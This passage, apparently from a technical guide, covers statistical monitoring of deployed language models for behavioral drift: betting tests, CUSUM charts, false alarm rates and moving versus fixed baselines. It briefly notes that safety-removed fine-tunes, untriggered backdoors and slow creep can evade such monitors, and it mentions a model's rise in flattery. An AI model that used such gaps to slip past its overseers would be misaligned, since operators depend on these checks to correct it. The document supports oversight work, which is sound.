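W_new = W_old × S

Here φ is a small neural network that converts a score into a bet. It learns from earlier prompts which scores the current model now produces more often, but the bettor must place each bet before the new answers arrive. Every value of φ lies strictly between −½ and ½, so the stake stays above zero.

For refusals, suppose φ is 0.1 for an answer and −0.1 for a refusal. If the baseline answers a prompt and the current model refuses it, the stake is multiplied by 1.2. If the baseline refuses and the current model answers, the stake is multiplied by 0.8. If both do the same, it doesn't change. When the two models behave identically, both kinds of disagreement are equally likely, so the bettor gains nothing on average.

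The operator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, that is 20. Suppose 1,000 bettors each start with a stake of 1 and stop if they reach 20. If there is no real change, the game gives them no advantage, so they end up with at most 1,000 in total on average, which means that on average at most 50 of them reach 20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, a bound known as Ville's inequality, which holds no matter how often the operator looks or how long the test runs.

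If the refusal rate rises from 4% to 6% and the two models' refusals are independent, only the current model refuses on about 5.8% of prompts, and only the baseline refuses on about 3.8%. The stake then reaches 20 after about 1,400 prompts, which is less than a day's sample. Larger bets, which multiply the stake by 1.4 after a win and 0.6 after a loss, would need about 17,000 prompts because the losses almost cancel the gains. A bad bet delays the alarm but can't raise the chance of a false one, so it is safe to train a neural network to choose the bets.

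Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to remove their safety training, saved ten altered versions of each, and scored the toxicity of the answers. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed only hundreds of prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each model had only 24 runs, so this amounts to at most one false alarm per model, and the mathematical bound is better evidence of a low false alarm rate than the experiment.

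A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. The betting test limits the chance of ever raising one, but it can be slow to detect a late change because the bettor may have lost most of the stake before the change happens. E-detectors avoid this delay by combining betting with the restarts of a CUSUM. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) recommends this approach for text because the usual way of setting a CUSUM threshold requires the data to have a known or simple distribution before the change, and a language model's outputs don't.

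The test also needs the baseline model's answers to the same prompts, so an operator who plans to retire a version should keep it available for testing or store enough of its answers.

### Changed, or changed enough to matter

With enough prompts, a good betting test will detect any difference, however small. This is a problem for an operator whose readings vary slightly between servers, as Kaplan's did, because the test may eventually signal a difference that nobody cares about. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, ε. The hypothesis that the test tries to reject is no longer "nothing has changed" but

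H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε

where P and P′ are the distributions of the two models' scores. The distance D is the largest average gain per prompt that any permitted bet could make. The bettor now has to pay a fee each time, so the factor becomes (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε. If the distance is within the tolerance, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1, and the 5% guarantee still holds.

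Suppose the operator wants an alarm only if the refusal rate has moved by more than one percentage point. If a disagreement can multiply the bettor's stake by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, a rise of exactly one point earns the bettor 0.1% per prompt on average, so the operator sets the tolerance ε to 0.001. A rise from 4% to 6% then takes about 5,700 prompts to detect, compared with about 1,400 without a tolerance, because showing that the rate has risen by more than a point takes more evidence than showing that it has risen at all.

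Richter and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as mathematics and converting code to text. All five versions became more toxic, but whether the test detected the change depended on the tolerance the auditor chose. With the tolerance set to the difference that other sampling settings produced in the original model, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run. As the tolerance increased toward each version's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell, and at the highest tolerances the test raised no alarms.

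The auditor can base the alarm threshold on a familiar difference. For translation, Richter and colleagues used the effect of adding a few examples to the prompt. They then compared Llama 3 with a model trained for multilingual work, and the test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. The multilingual model translated better, so the difference that raised the alarm was an improvement.

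The allowance in a CUSUM, k, also acts as a tolerance, because the running total tends to return to zero when the change is smaller than k. But the usual allowance of half a standard deviation shrinks as the sample grows. It is 0.22 percentage points with 2,000 requests a day and 0.01 points with a million, so the larger sample would trigger alarms over changes that make no practical difference. An operator with that much data should set the allowance in percentage points, at half the smallest change that would matter.

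Someone has to judge the smallest increase in refusals that would justify an investigation, because statistics can't determine it. This is like setting a specification limit, except that the limit applies to the change in behavior rather than to the behavior itself.

A tolerance also doesn't help with rare but serious changes. Richter and colleagues warn that their test can miss a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger. The test also needs a usable score, and they consider measuring complex behaviors such as deception an open problem. Setting tolerances for several behaviors at once remains unsolved too, and using many charts raises the chance of a false alarm.

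### Thresholds borrowed from another model

Developers replace models often, and an alarm threshold set for the old version can fail on the new one. Şenol (2026) provides evidence of this in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Three models worked through 100-turn dialogues, tracking a changing state such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and every turn had an exact answer. In 18 of each model's dialogues, the questions changed in difficulty at scheduled points, and Şenol tested whether a monitor would detect the resulting change in accuracy.

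In this part of the study, the models received a correct summary of the current state at every turn. When they had to rely on the full transcript, their accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% after 20 turns, even when the questions stayed easy. That decline would have left no stable period for a monitor to use as its baseline.

Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. It detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. The rule's design caused part of the failure. It averaged 20 turns at a time and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't signal before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34.

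A later analysis compared each turn with the first 30 turns of the same dialogue. Detections rose to 14 of 18 for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma. But the threshold, which again came from GPT-4o-mini, also triggered in 3 of 12 Llama dialogues where the difficulty hadn't changed, compared with none of 12 for GPT-4o-mini. Şenol ran this analysis after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than the original test.

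Even zero false alarms for GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that the false alarm rate is low. If a rule raises no alarm in n unchanged dialogues, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 22% for 12 dialogues. An operator would need 59 unchanged dialogues without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

A single conversation also contains too little information to detect most changes. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and the monitor averages 20 turns. Şenol calculates that a single check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will detect a drop in accuracy 80% of the time only if the drop is at least 24 points. If the monitor checks 67 times and keeps the total false alarm risk at 5%, the drop has to be 38 points. Combining 18 conversations reduces the 38 points to 9. Şenol recommends combining conversations, which is easy for operators with many users,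 but the study had too few combined groups to confirm their false alarm rate.

Şenol's results also show the risk of looking for change in only one direction. With the full transcript, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the dialogue, while the similarity between its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A rule that raised an alarm only when the answers became less alike would have missed this. A two-sided rule might have caught it, but the rise would have looked like improved reliability.

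### Observations that depend on each other

Textbook run lengths are calculated for independent observations. Xie points out that a deployed model's interactions usually aren't independent, because people choose their next prompt after reading the last answer, and tools feed their results back into the conversation.

The standard formula understates how much the daily refusal rate varies when requests in a day's sample are positively correlated. Suppose the 2,000 sampled requests come from 400 conversations with five requests each, and refusals within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the daily rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and the standard deviation is 0.59 points instead of 0.44. Limits at 2.7% and 5.3% are then 2.2 standard deviations from the average, and false alarms occur about every 39 days instead of every 370. Sampling one request from each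 conversation avoids this correlation.

False alarms become more frequent when results on neighboring days are correlated. For example, a news story may raise the refusal rate for a week, so one high day makes another more likely. If consecutive days have a correlation of 0.3, they fall on the same side of the average about 60% of the time instead of half the time. A rule that raises an alarm after eight days in a row on the same side would then produce a false alarm roughly every 90 days instead of every 255. CUSUM and EWMA charts also raise more false alarms, because they combine data from neighboring days.

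A Shewhart chart with the correct standard deviation is less affected. But the limits will be too narrow if the operator estimates the standard deviation from the differences between consecutive days, as Laney's correction does. Neighboring days are more alike than distant ones, so their differences understate the full variation. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.3, the estimate is about 16% too low, and false alarms come about once every 83 days.

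One remedy is to predict each day's rate from the previous days and chart the prediction errors, which should be closer to independent than the rates themselves. Another, for a model with enough history, is to run the alarm rule on real data from a long period without changes and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

The betting test is less vulnerable because each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before. If both models receive the same prompt and conversation history, a rush of sensitive requests affects both, and the bettor gains no advantage from it. Ordinary charts of live traffic lack this protection, so Xie suggests looking for a change in how scores depend on the past rather than in the scores alone. Once an alarm confirms such a change, the old calibration may no longer hold, and the operator may have to recalculate the thresholds.

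## What false alarms cost and how to limit them

A single control chart checked daily, with the usual limits of three standard deviations, raises a false alarm about once a year. But an operator looking for unexpected drift needs many charts, because nobody knows in advance which behavior will change. Each measure has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm on any given day, so an operator who charts 200 independent measures should expect 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54 false alarms a day, or about one every two days. If the measures are related, the average stays the same, but the false alarms arrive in clusters.

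### How many alarms are real

Suppose a real change is present on one measure-day in 1,000 (a measure-day is one measure on one day), and the chart catches it 90% of the time. In 500 days, the 200 charts cover 100,000 measure-days. A real change is present on 100 of them, and the charts signal on 90. On the other 99,900, they raise about 270 false alarms. Only 90 of the 360 alarms, or a quarter, are real. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

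P(change | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0027) ≈ 0.25

More sensitive charts would hardly help, since even catching every change would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 27%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level instead would raise that share to 77%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects computer intrusions. In his example, a small network produces a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false.

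Some intrusion detectors look for known patterns of attack, much as a rule check looks for known violations. Others, called anomaly detectors, flag anything unusual for a particular user or machine, as a drift monitor does. Axelsson notes that anomaly detection can catch abuses that are hard to write into a security policy. But the anomaly detectors in his comparison had false alarm rates at least ten times too high for his example, though his evidence on them came from a single 1993 study.

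A quarter may also be too high for drift, because drift lasts. If each change lasts ten days, a chart signals about nine times for it. The 200 charts together then have one new change every 50 days and 27 false alarms in the same period. Counting repeated signals for the same change as one alarm, only about one alarm in 28 reveals a new change.

Nobody knows how often deployed models really change, but an operator can still estimate what share of alarms are false. If the charts signal 72 times in 100 days and would signal 54 times by chance alone, about three quarters of the alarms are probably false. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, apply this reasoning to an American rating system that gives hospitals one star or five if they fall outside the central 90% of expected results. By chance alone, 5% of hospitals would fall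 at each end. The system reported 10% to 15%, so between a third and a half of the hospitals at each end were probably there by luck.

### What too many alarms do to people

Hospitals have long dealt with false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that indicated one of six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

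A few patients caused a large share of the alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of those the nurses checked, because the heart signal was weak in six of the seven available traces, though the seventh was readable. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the default limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The readings were correct, but that heart rate was usual for the patient, and a limit based on the patient's own baseline would have allowed for it.

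Even a true alarm often required no action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 episodes reached 30 seconds, when guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so the staff couldn't safely ignore these alarms.

The study counted alarms but did not measure how nurses reacted to them. Evidence of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because alarms are so frequent, comes from other sources. In a case the press reported in 2010, a hospital patient died after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, cites estimates that responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care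 nurse's working time. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or switched them off when they shouldn't have. Both papers rely on earlier work for these findings, so they add little independent evidence, but the findings are consistent with the investigators' conclusion.

An engineer who finds one false alarm every two days in a queue is under far less strain than a nurse who hears 187 a day. Axelsson argues that the share of false alarms also matters, because security staff who keep finding nothing will learn to ignore alarms, even if they have time to investigate them all. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested to him that most operators have stopped trusting the alarms by the time half of them are false. In the example with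 200 charts, more than half the alarms are false.

### Harold Shipman and the other doctors

Harold Shipman murdered his patients undetected from 1975 until 1998, when a badly forged will exposed him. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, and it asked statisticians whether charting his patients' deaths could have revealed the murders sooner.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied a relative of the CUSUM chart to deaths among Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), the chart could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. Counting probable victims, he had killed about 64 people by then and went on to kill nearly 200 more. In practice nobody could have drawn the chart, because data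 on death rates for individual family doctors were not available.

A chart of one known murderer can't show how many innocent doctors the same method would flag, so in *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on patient deaths from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 family doctors. A threshold designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations flagged 33 doctors, including Shipman, and one designed to detect a rise of four flagged 12. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rates, national monitoring would have flagged about 860 doctors besides Shipman at the lower threshold or 290 at the higher one.

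These charts would also have detected Shipman much later than 1985, partly because the data began in 1993. A statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, estimates that the signal would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that Shipman had about 10 excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, a rise of 1.7 standard deviations, and nearly 40 a year by 1998, a rise of 6.6 standard deviations. The higher threshold flagged fewer innocent doctors, but it was suited to detecting the rate at which he was killing near the end.

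Chance alone did not explain the high death rates of the other 11 doctors above the higher threshold. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of them and confirmed that their patients' death rates were between 45% and 139% above the local average, after adjusting for age and sex. About 37% of the deaths had occurred in private hospitals and nursing homes, compared with 22% in the county as a whole, and the doctors with the largest share of deaths in these places had the highest death rates. The rates were most likely high because these doctors looked after many nursing-home residents.

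Two experienced doctors also read the notes of 153 of the patients who had died. They found no evidence of poor care, although in 39 cases the notes had too little information for either doctor to be sure about the death certificate. Billett and colleagues call the investigation "time-consuming and costly" and warn against treating the nursing homes as a complete explanation, since care in a home can be poor and nobody knew how many deaths to expect there.

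The death rates really were high, so these were not false alarms in the strict sense. A stricter statistical test would not have removed them, because an excess with an innocent cause can be as large as one caused by wrongdoing. The remedy was better data on case mix, as it is when an assistant refuses more often because its users have changed. Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003) quotes the Imperial team as recommending the charts for a "first pass analysis" and cautioning that they cannot explain an apparently poor result.

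### Setting the threshold by cost

The usual three-sigma limits ignore what an error costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the cost of ignoring a real change and F the cost of acting when nothing has changed. Ignoring the alarm costs p × M on average, and acting on it costs (1 − p) × F, so the operator should act if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a missed change costs $30,000 and a needless investigation costs $300. Investigating is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real, so an operator should investigate even when three quarters of alarms are false. If a needless rollback costs $300,000, the alarm has to be 91% likely to be real to justify one. The cost of a false alarm should also include the loss of trust in the alarms, which worsens as false alarms accumulate.

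The same comparison can help decide where to set the limits. The table covers 1,000 days of the 200 charts, with a real change on 200 measure-days. Three-sigma limits catch a change of this size 90% of the time. The last two columns give the total loss from false alarms and misses, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Limits, in standard deviations | False alarms | Changed measure-days missed | Share of alarms that are real | Cost if a miss is 10 times as costly as a false alarm | Cost if a miss is 100 times as costly |
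|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2,480 | 7 | 7% | 2,560 | 3,230 |
| 3 | 540 | 20 | 25% | 740 | 2,540 |
| 3.5 | 93 | 43 | 63% | 530 | 4,440 |
| 4 | 13 | 78 | 91% | 790 | 7,800 |

Among these four choices, limits of 3.5 standard deviations work best if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and limits of 3 work best if it is 100 times as bad. An operator could therefore reasonably use wider limits for answer length than for dangerous medical advice. The table treats each day separately, so it overstates the harm from wide limits when a change lasts and the chart can still catch it the next day. The result also depends on guesses about how often models change and how much harm a change does.

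### Controlling the false discovery rate

Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of alarms that are false. This is less strict than limiting the chance of any false alarm across all the charts. For 200 charts, keeping that chance to 5% a day would require limits of about 3.7 standard deviations.

The standard procedure converts each measure's result into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed. The operator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. Every measure up to that position raises an alarm.

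With 200 measures and q = 10%, the cutoffs for the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020. If those p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0030, and no later one meets its cutoff, the first three measures trigger alarms. If no other measure had stood out that day, the third measure's p-value of 0.0012 would have ranked first and missed the cutoff of 0.0005. Taking the other measures into account makes sense statistically, because several extreme results together suggest that something has happened, but it means that the same refusal rate can trigger an alarm one day and not the next.

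Spiegelhalter and colleagues found this hard to justify to a general audience when designing a system that could scan about 200,000 charts of hospital deaths. Keeping false alarms below 10% of all alarms had generally led to a cutoff near p = 0.001, so they fixed it there. The right cutoff depends on how common real changes are, so theirs may not suit another system. In the 200-chart example, a cutoff of 0.001 would produce a false alarm every five days, and more than half of all alarms would still be false.

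Controlling the rate means missing more real changes. When only one measure has changed, it usually has to meet the strictest cutoff, which lowers the chance of catching the change in the example from 90% to about 79% a day. The 10% limit also applies to each day's batch of results, and on a day without real changes every alarm is false. Since most days in the example have no real change, false alarms would still make up well over a third of the year's alarms.

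### Requiring the signal to persist

Real drift lasts, while a chance fluctuation usually disappears by the next day. If the operator waits for two consecutive days outside the same three-sigma limit, the 200 charts together produce a false alarm only about once in four years. But small changes become almost undetectable, because the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation grows from 44 days to more than five years.

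Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations, while still requiring two days in a row beyond the same limit, works much better. Each chart then raises a false alarm about every 990 days instead of every 370, and detects the rise of one standard deviation after an average of 46 days, almost as fast as before. The main drawback is that even a huge change takes two days to trigger an alarm. For the assistant whose refusal rate jumped from 4% to 6% on a million requests a day, the extra day means 20,000 more refusals than at the old rate.

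In the cardiac unit that Drew and colleagues studied, monitors raised 6,196 alarms for a shift in one part of the heart trace that can indicate reduced blood flow to the heart. Doctors count the shift as a sign of reduced flow only if it lasts at least a minute, and just 9% of the alarms lasted longer than that. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have prevented most of the shorter ones, but staff would have learned about genuine cases a minute later.

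Requiring a change to persist before acting on it doesn't rule out every harmless cause, since a news story can affect users' questions for a week. It can also hide an intermittent fault, which may never cause two bad days in a row. An operator who uses probes can avoid much of the delay by rerunning them as soon as the first alarm goes off. If the result came from randomness in the model's answers, it probably won't recur.

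### Pooling related measures

An operator can reduce false alarms by using fewer charts. If the operator combines the 200 measures into 20 groups of ten and charts each group's average, false alarms fall from one every two days to one every 18 or 19 days. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a similar step for hospitals, where the regulator combined related conditions because some groups of patients were too small to chart separately.

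Pooling makes a shared change easier to detect. If all ten measures in a group rise by one standard deviation, the group average rises by √10, or about 3.2, of its own standard deviations. The pooled chart then has a 56% chance of signaling each day, compared with about a 21% chance that at least one of the ten separate charts signals.

Pooling makes a change in a single measure much harder to see. A change that a separate chart would catch 90% of the time has only a 5% chance of triggering the pooled chart, because the other nine measures dilute it, as happened with Kaplan's overall score. Pooling suits measures that are likely to change together, such as refusals of several kinds of medical question. An average of refusals, answer length and flattery would mostly hide a change in any one of them.

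### A cheap check before an expensive one

The operator can also keep sensitive charts and screen each alarm with a short check before investigating it fully. Suppose a full investigation takes eight hours, so investigating all 360 alarms from the 500-day example would take 2,880 hours. If a 15-minute check correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, the checks take 90 hours and leave 108 alarms, of which 81 are real. Investigating those 108 takes 864 hours. The total work falls by about two thirds, to 954 hours, and three quarters of the full investigations find a real change, but the check dismisses nine real alarms.

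For a model, the first check could be to rerun the probes, look for a recent release or a new version of the scorer, and compare the case mix with the baseline. England's hospital regulator ran a similar first check on its mortality alerts, and in one year it pursued only 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned.

A quick check works only if someone has already recorded the necessary data. The share of patients living in nursing homes might have explained many of the alarms about family doctors within minutes, but Billett and colleagues could not get that number from the patient register. They had to match registration and death records, which was slow. An operator who doesn't log the kinds of requests an assistant receives would have similar trouble ruling out a change in users as the cause of an alarm.

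Reviewers can also use the check to explain alarms away, because "the users have changed" is nearly always plausible. Spiegelhalter and Best ask for a cautious investigation, in several stages, into the reason for each signal. For refusals, the reviewer can test the explanation with the chart adjusted for case mix. If that chart signals too, a change in users probably isn't the whole cause, and the alarm should get a full investigation.

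## When normal behavior legitimately changes

Suppose the operator decides that the assistant refuses too much and releases an update that lowers the refusal rate from 4% to 3%. A chart with its baseline fixed at 4% and its lower limit at 2.7% will raise an alarm on about one day in five for as long as it runs, even though the operator wanted the change. If the baseline is instead the average of the last 30 days, the alarms will stop within a month, but they would also stop if a fault had caused the drop.

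A fixed baseline flags every intended improvement as drift. With a moving baseline, any change eventually counts as normal, and a slow change may never be flagged.

### Agents that learn from one another

The dilemma is hardest to avoid with AI agents that keep memories, because people expect their behavior to change as they learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five such agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and ten with answers that changed over time, such as "What is the weather today?" Each agent started with the answers to a different ten questions. At every step, it picked another agent and asked it five questions, favoring those it had not asked recently. The agent being asked answered only from its own memory and otherwise replied "I don't know".

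These agents had to learn in order to stay useful. When they never replaced an existing answer, their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When they stored new answers and preferred recent ones, they were much more accurate, but their behavior kept changing.

Helm and colleagues charted the group's behavior as one number per step. They asked every agent the questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers had similar lists. They used the distance between lists to measure how differently two agents answered, and how much an agent's answers differed from its own earlier ones. They used these distances to give every agent a position at each step on a common scale, with agents that answered alike close together. They then compared the group's positions at every pair of steps and arranged the steps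 along a line, placing steps close together if the group had behaved similarly at both. Each step's place on that line was the number they charted.

This number shows that the group has changed, but not which agent changed or whether the change was good. Helm and colleagues also calculated all the positions together after the simulation ended. A live monitor would have to fix the scale beforehand, using a reference period.

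They first calculated fixed limits from steps 100 to 300. After that, the group drifted below its old average and repeatedly crossed the lower limit. When they recalculated the limits at each step from the previous 200 steps, the group stayed mostly inside them. They call the fixed chart's signals false alarms and conclude that systems like this need moving limits.

But the fixed chart had correctly detected a change in the agents' behavior. The change didn't need fixing, much like the high patient death rates of doctors who treat many nursing-home residents. In such a case, the operator has no way to find out why the agents changed. The simulation is also small, and its agents only look up answers and pass them on, so it doesn't show how quickly real agents drift.

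### Why a lasting change disappears

Suppose the refusal rate jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, and the operator calculates the control chart's average and limits from the last 30 days. The chart has about a 50% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. The new figures then raise the average and widen the limits, as they do in the C1 method for detecting disease outbreaks, and by the fourth day the chance of an alarm has fallen to about 10%.

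After 30 days, every figure in the window comes from after the jump. Today's figure and the figures it is compared with are all higher by the same amount, so the difference between them is what it would have been without the jump, and the chart returns to its ordinary false alarm rate. Helm and colleagues prove this for a window of any length, provided the change affects the level of the figures but not their scatter.

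A gradual change, whether deliberate or accidental, may never create a large enough gap to trigger an alarm.

A CUSUM chart adds up small differences, which solves the problem only if the reference is fixed. With a moving reference, the differences shrink to zero as the reference catches up. The total then contains only the differences added while the change was entering the window, and the daily allowance soon reduces it to zero. Helm and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the reference, so any statistic built on the same reference will share it. But with a fixed reference, a CUSUM also adds up legitimate changes.

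They conjecture that no monitor can both adapt to legitimate change without extra alarms and detect every harmful change an adversary might introduce. Nobody has proved this. Their proofs cover only fixed and moving limits, and the proof for moving limits assumes that readings are independent and stable when nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge was not true in their simulation. They also suspect that for any particular pattern of change, some monitor could detect it. If so, running several different charts would help.

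Even if the conjecture is true, an operator has evidence besides the model's behavior. The release log records when something changed, and the engineers know what they meant to change.

### A slow creep in refusals

Suppose the assistant's refusal rate rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day, which is just under 0.01 percentage points. The previous 30 days are on average 15.5 days ago, so their average refusal rate is 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31 standard deviations below the current rate. This gap stays the same however long the rise continues. The table assumes limits of three standard deviations and ignores the slight increase in scatter as the rate rises.

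| Day | Refusal rate | Distance from fixed baseline | Chance of an alarm that day, fixed | Distance from 30-day average | Chance of an alarm that day, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3% | 0.6 | 0.8% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 4.5% | 1.2 | 3.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 2.0 | 16% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| 150 | 5.3% | 3.0 | 50% | 0.31 | 0.4% |

The creep shortens the average time between alarms on the moving chart from about 370 days to about 250, a change no operator would notice. If an alarm goes off, the next day's figure will almost certainly be back inside the limits, and the operator will probably dismiss the alarm as chance. By day 150, the assistant is refusing a third more requests than at the start.

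The fixed chart has an even chance of signaling by about day 60 and is almost certain to have signaled by day 100. A CUSUM with a fixed reference is faster, because the average daily excess over the usual allowance of 0.5 would bring its total to the threshold of 5 by about day 47. If the CUSUM uses the 30-day average as its reference instead, the gap of 0.31 is smaller than the allowance, so the total keeps falling back toward zero.

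The operator could also compare today's figure with a moving one-month window that ended 90 days ago. The distance is then about 2.1 standard deviations, and the daily chance of an alarm is about 19%. But an intended change of the same size would also keep triggering alarms for three months.

### An anchor beside the moving window

A simple compromise is to run both charts. The moving chart detects sudden changes, even after years of accepted ones, and the fixed-baseline chart shows how much change has accumulated. If both signal, the behavior has probably changed recently. If only the fixed chart signals, the change was either slow or old enough for the moving window to have absorbed it, so the operator should search further back in the release log.

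An anchor can also be a set of questions that never changes. In Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, the proposal is to test every update on two sets, a permanent one to find out whether old behavior has survived and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions. For the permanent set, they suggest measuring how often two successive versions treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

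Here g_t(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, refusing it or passing it to a person. D can reveal changes that don't show up in a rate. If two versions each refuse 4% of requests but only half of the refused requests are the same, the refusal rate is unchanged but D is 4%. Abbas and colleagues stress that a difference between versions isn't a failure in itself, because the new version may be better. Operators can use the differences to find which requests to read. D doesn't detect changes in the content of answers, so they recommend scoring that too.

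Their paper is conceptual and reports no tests of the measure. The operator would first have to run one version twice on the same requests, as in Kaplan's null test. If a version disagrees with itself on 3% of requests, a D of 4% means much less than it seems to.

The model that grades a system also needs an anchor, because it can change too. *Who Drifted* uses a fixed anchor set to tell whether the system has changed or only its grader. The anchor set isn't enough if the alarm rule is weak. On one dataset, a classical change detector caught a real but subtle rise in the grader's leniency in only 8% of runs, the same as its false alarm rate. A betting test using the same anchor data caught the change.

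### When to replace the baseline

Once the operator has accepted a change, the fixed chart needs a new baseline, or it will keep signaling a change that everyone knows about. Resetting the baseline automatically is dangerous, because a baseline that resets every quarter is a moving baseline with large steps. In the example of the creeping refusal rate, each reset would add another 1.8 standard deviations of drift to the baseline without anyone deciding to accept it.

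A safer rule is to update the baseline only when a named person accepts a documented change. The record should include what changed and why, which measures moved, and whether the new behavior still follows the written rules. This takes work, and reviewers under pressure may approve whatever they are shown, but someone can check their decisions later.

Behavior can drift too far even when the operator reviews each change carefully. If each of six releases raises the refusal rate by 0.3 percentage points, and the operator tolerates changes of up to one point, every release passes when compared with the one before it. But the fourth release is 1.2 points above the original, which exceeds the limit. The operator should therefore keep the original baseline and compare each release with both it and the latest accepted version.

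If a fault appears while the operator is still measuring the new baseline, the baseline will include it. Probe results from before the release can serve as a provisional baseline. If live behavior settles into a different pattern, the operator needs to explain the difference before accepting it as normal.

### Writing down the expected changes

Most releases change many things on purpose, so alarms afterwards are hard to interpret. The people responsible can nearly always think of a reason why a change was to be expected. They have less room to do so if they write down their expectations beforehand, with a direction and a size for each one. Here is an invented example:

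| Measure | Before release | Expected after release | Actual | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of sensitive requests | 22% | 10–14% | 12% | Accept |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2% | No change | 2.1%, within limits | None |
| False claims endorsed on probes | 5% | 3% or less | 5% | Find out why the fix failed |
| Average answer length | 300 words | No change | 390 words | Investigate |

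Only the last two rows need attention. A conventional chart would have flagged the first row, which is fine, and missed the third, where the problem is that nothing changed. Longer answers may be harmless or even welcome, but nobody intended them, so the team doesn't yet know what else the same cause has affected.

The method fails if the list of expected changes is too vague. An entry such as "refusals may change" would allow almost any change in refusals. The method also covers only behavior that somebody measures. A list for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have revealed the rise in flattery only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery.

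### Plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has turned this idea into a formal procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This slows retraining on new data, even when retraining would help patients. In 2022, Congress authorized an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies for authorization. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another review.

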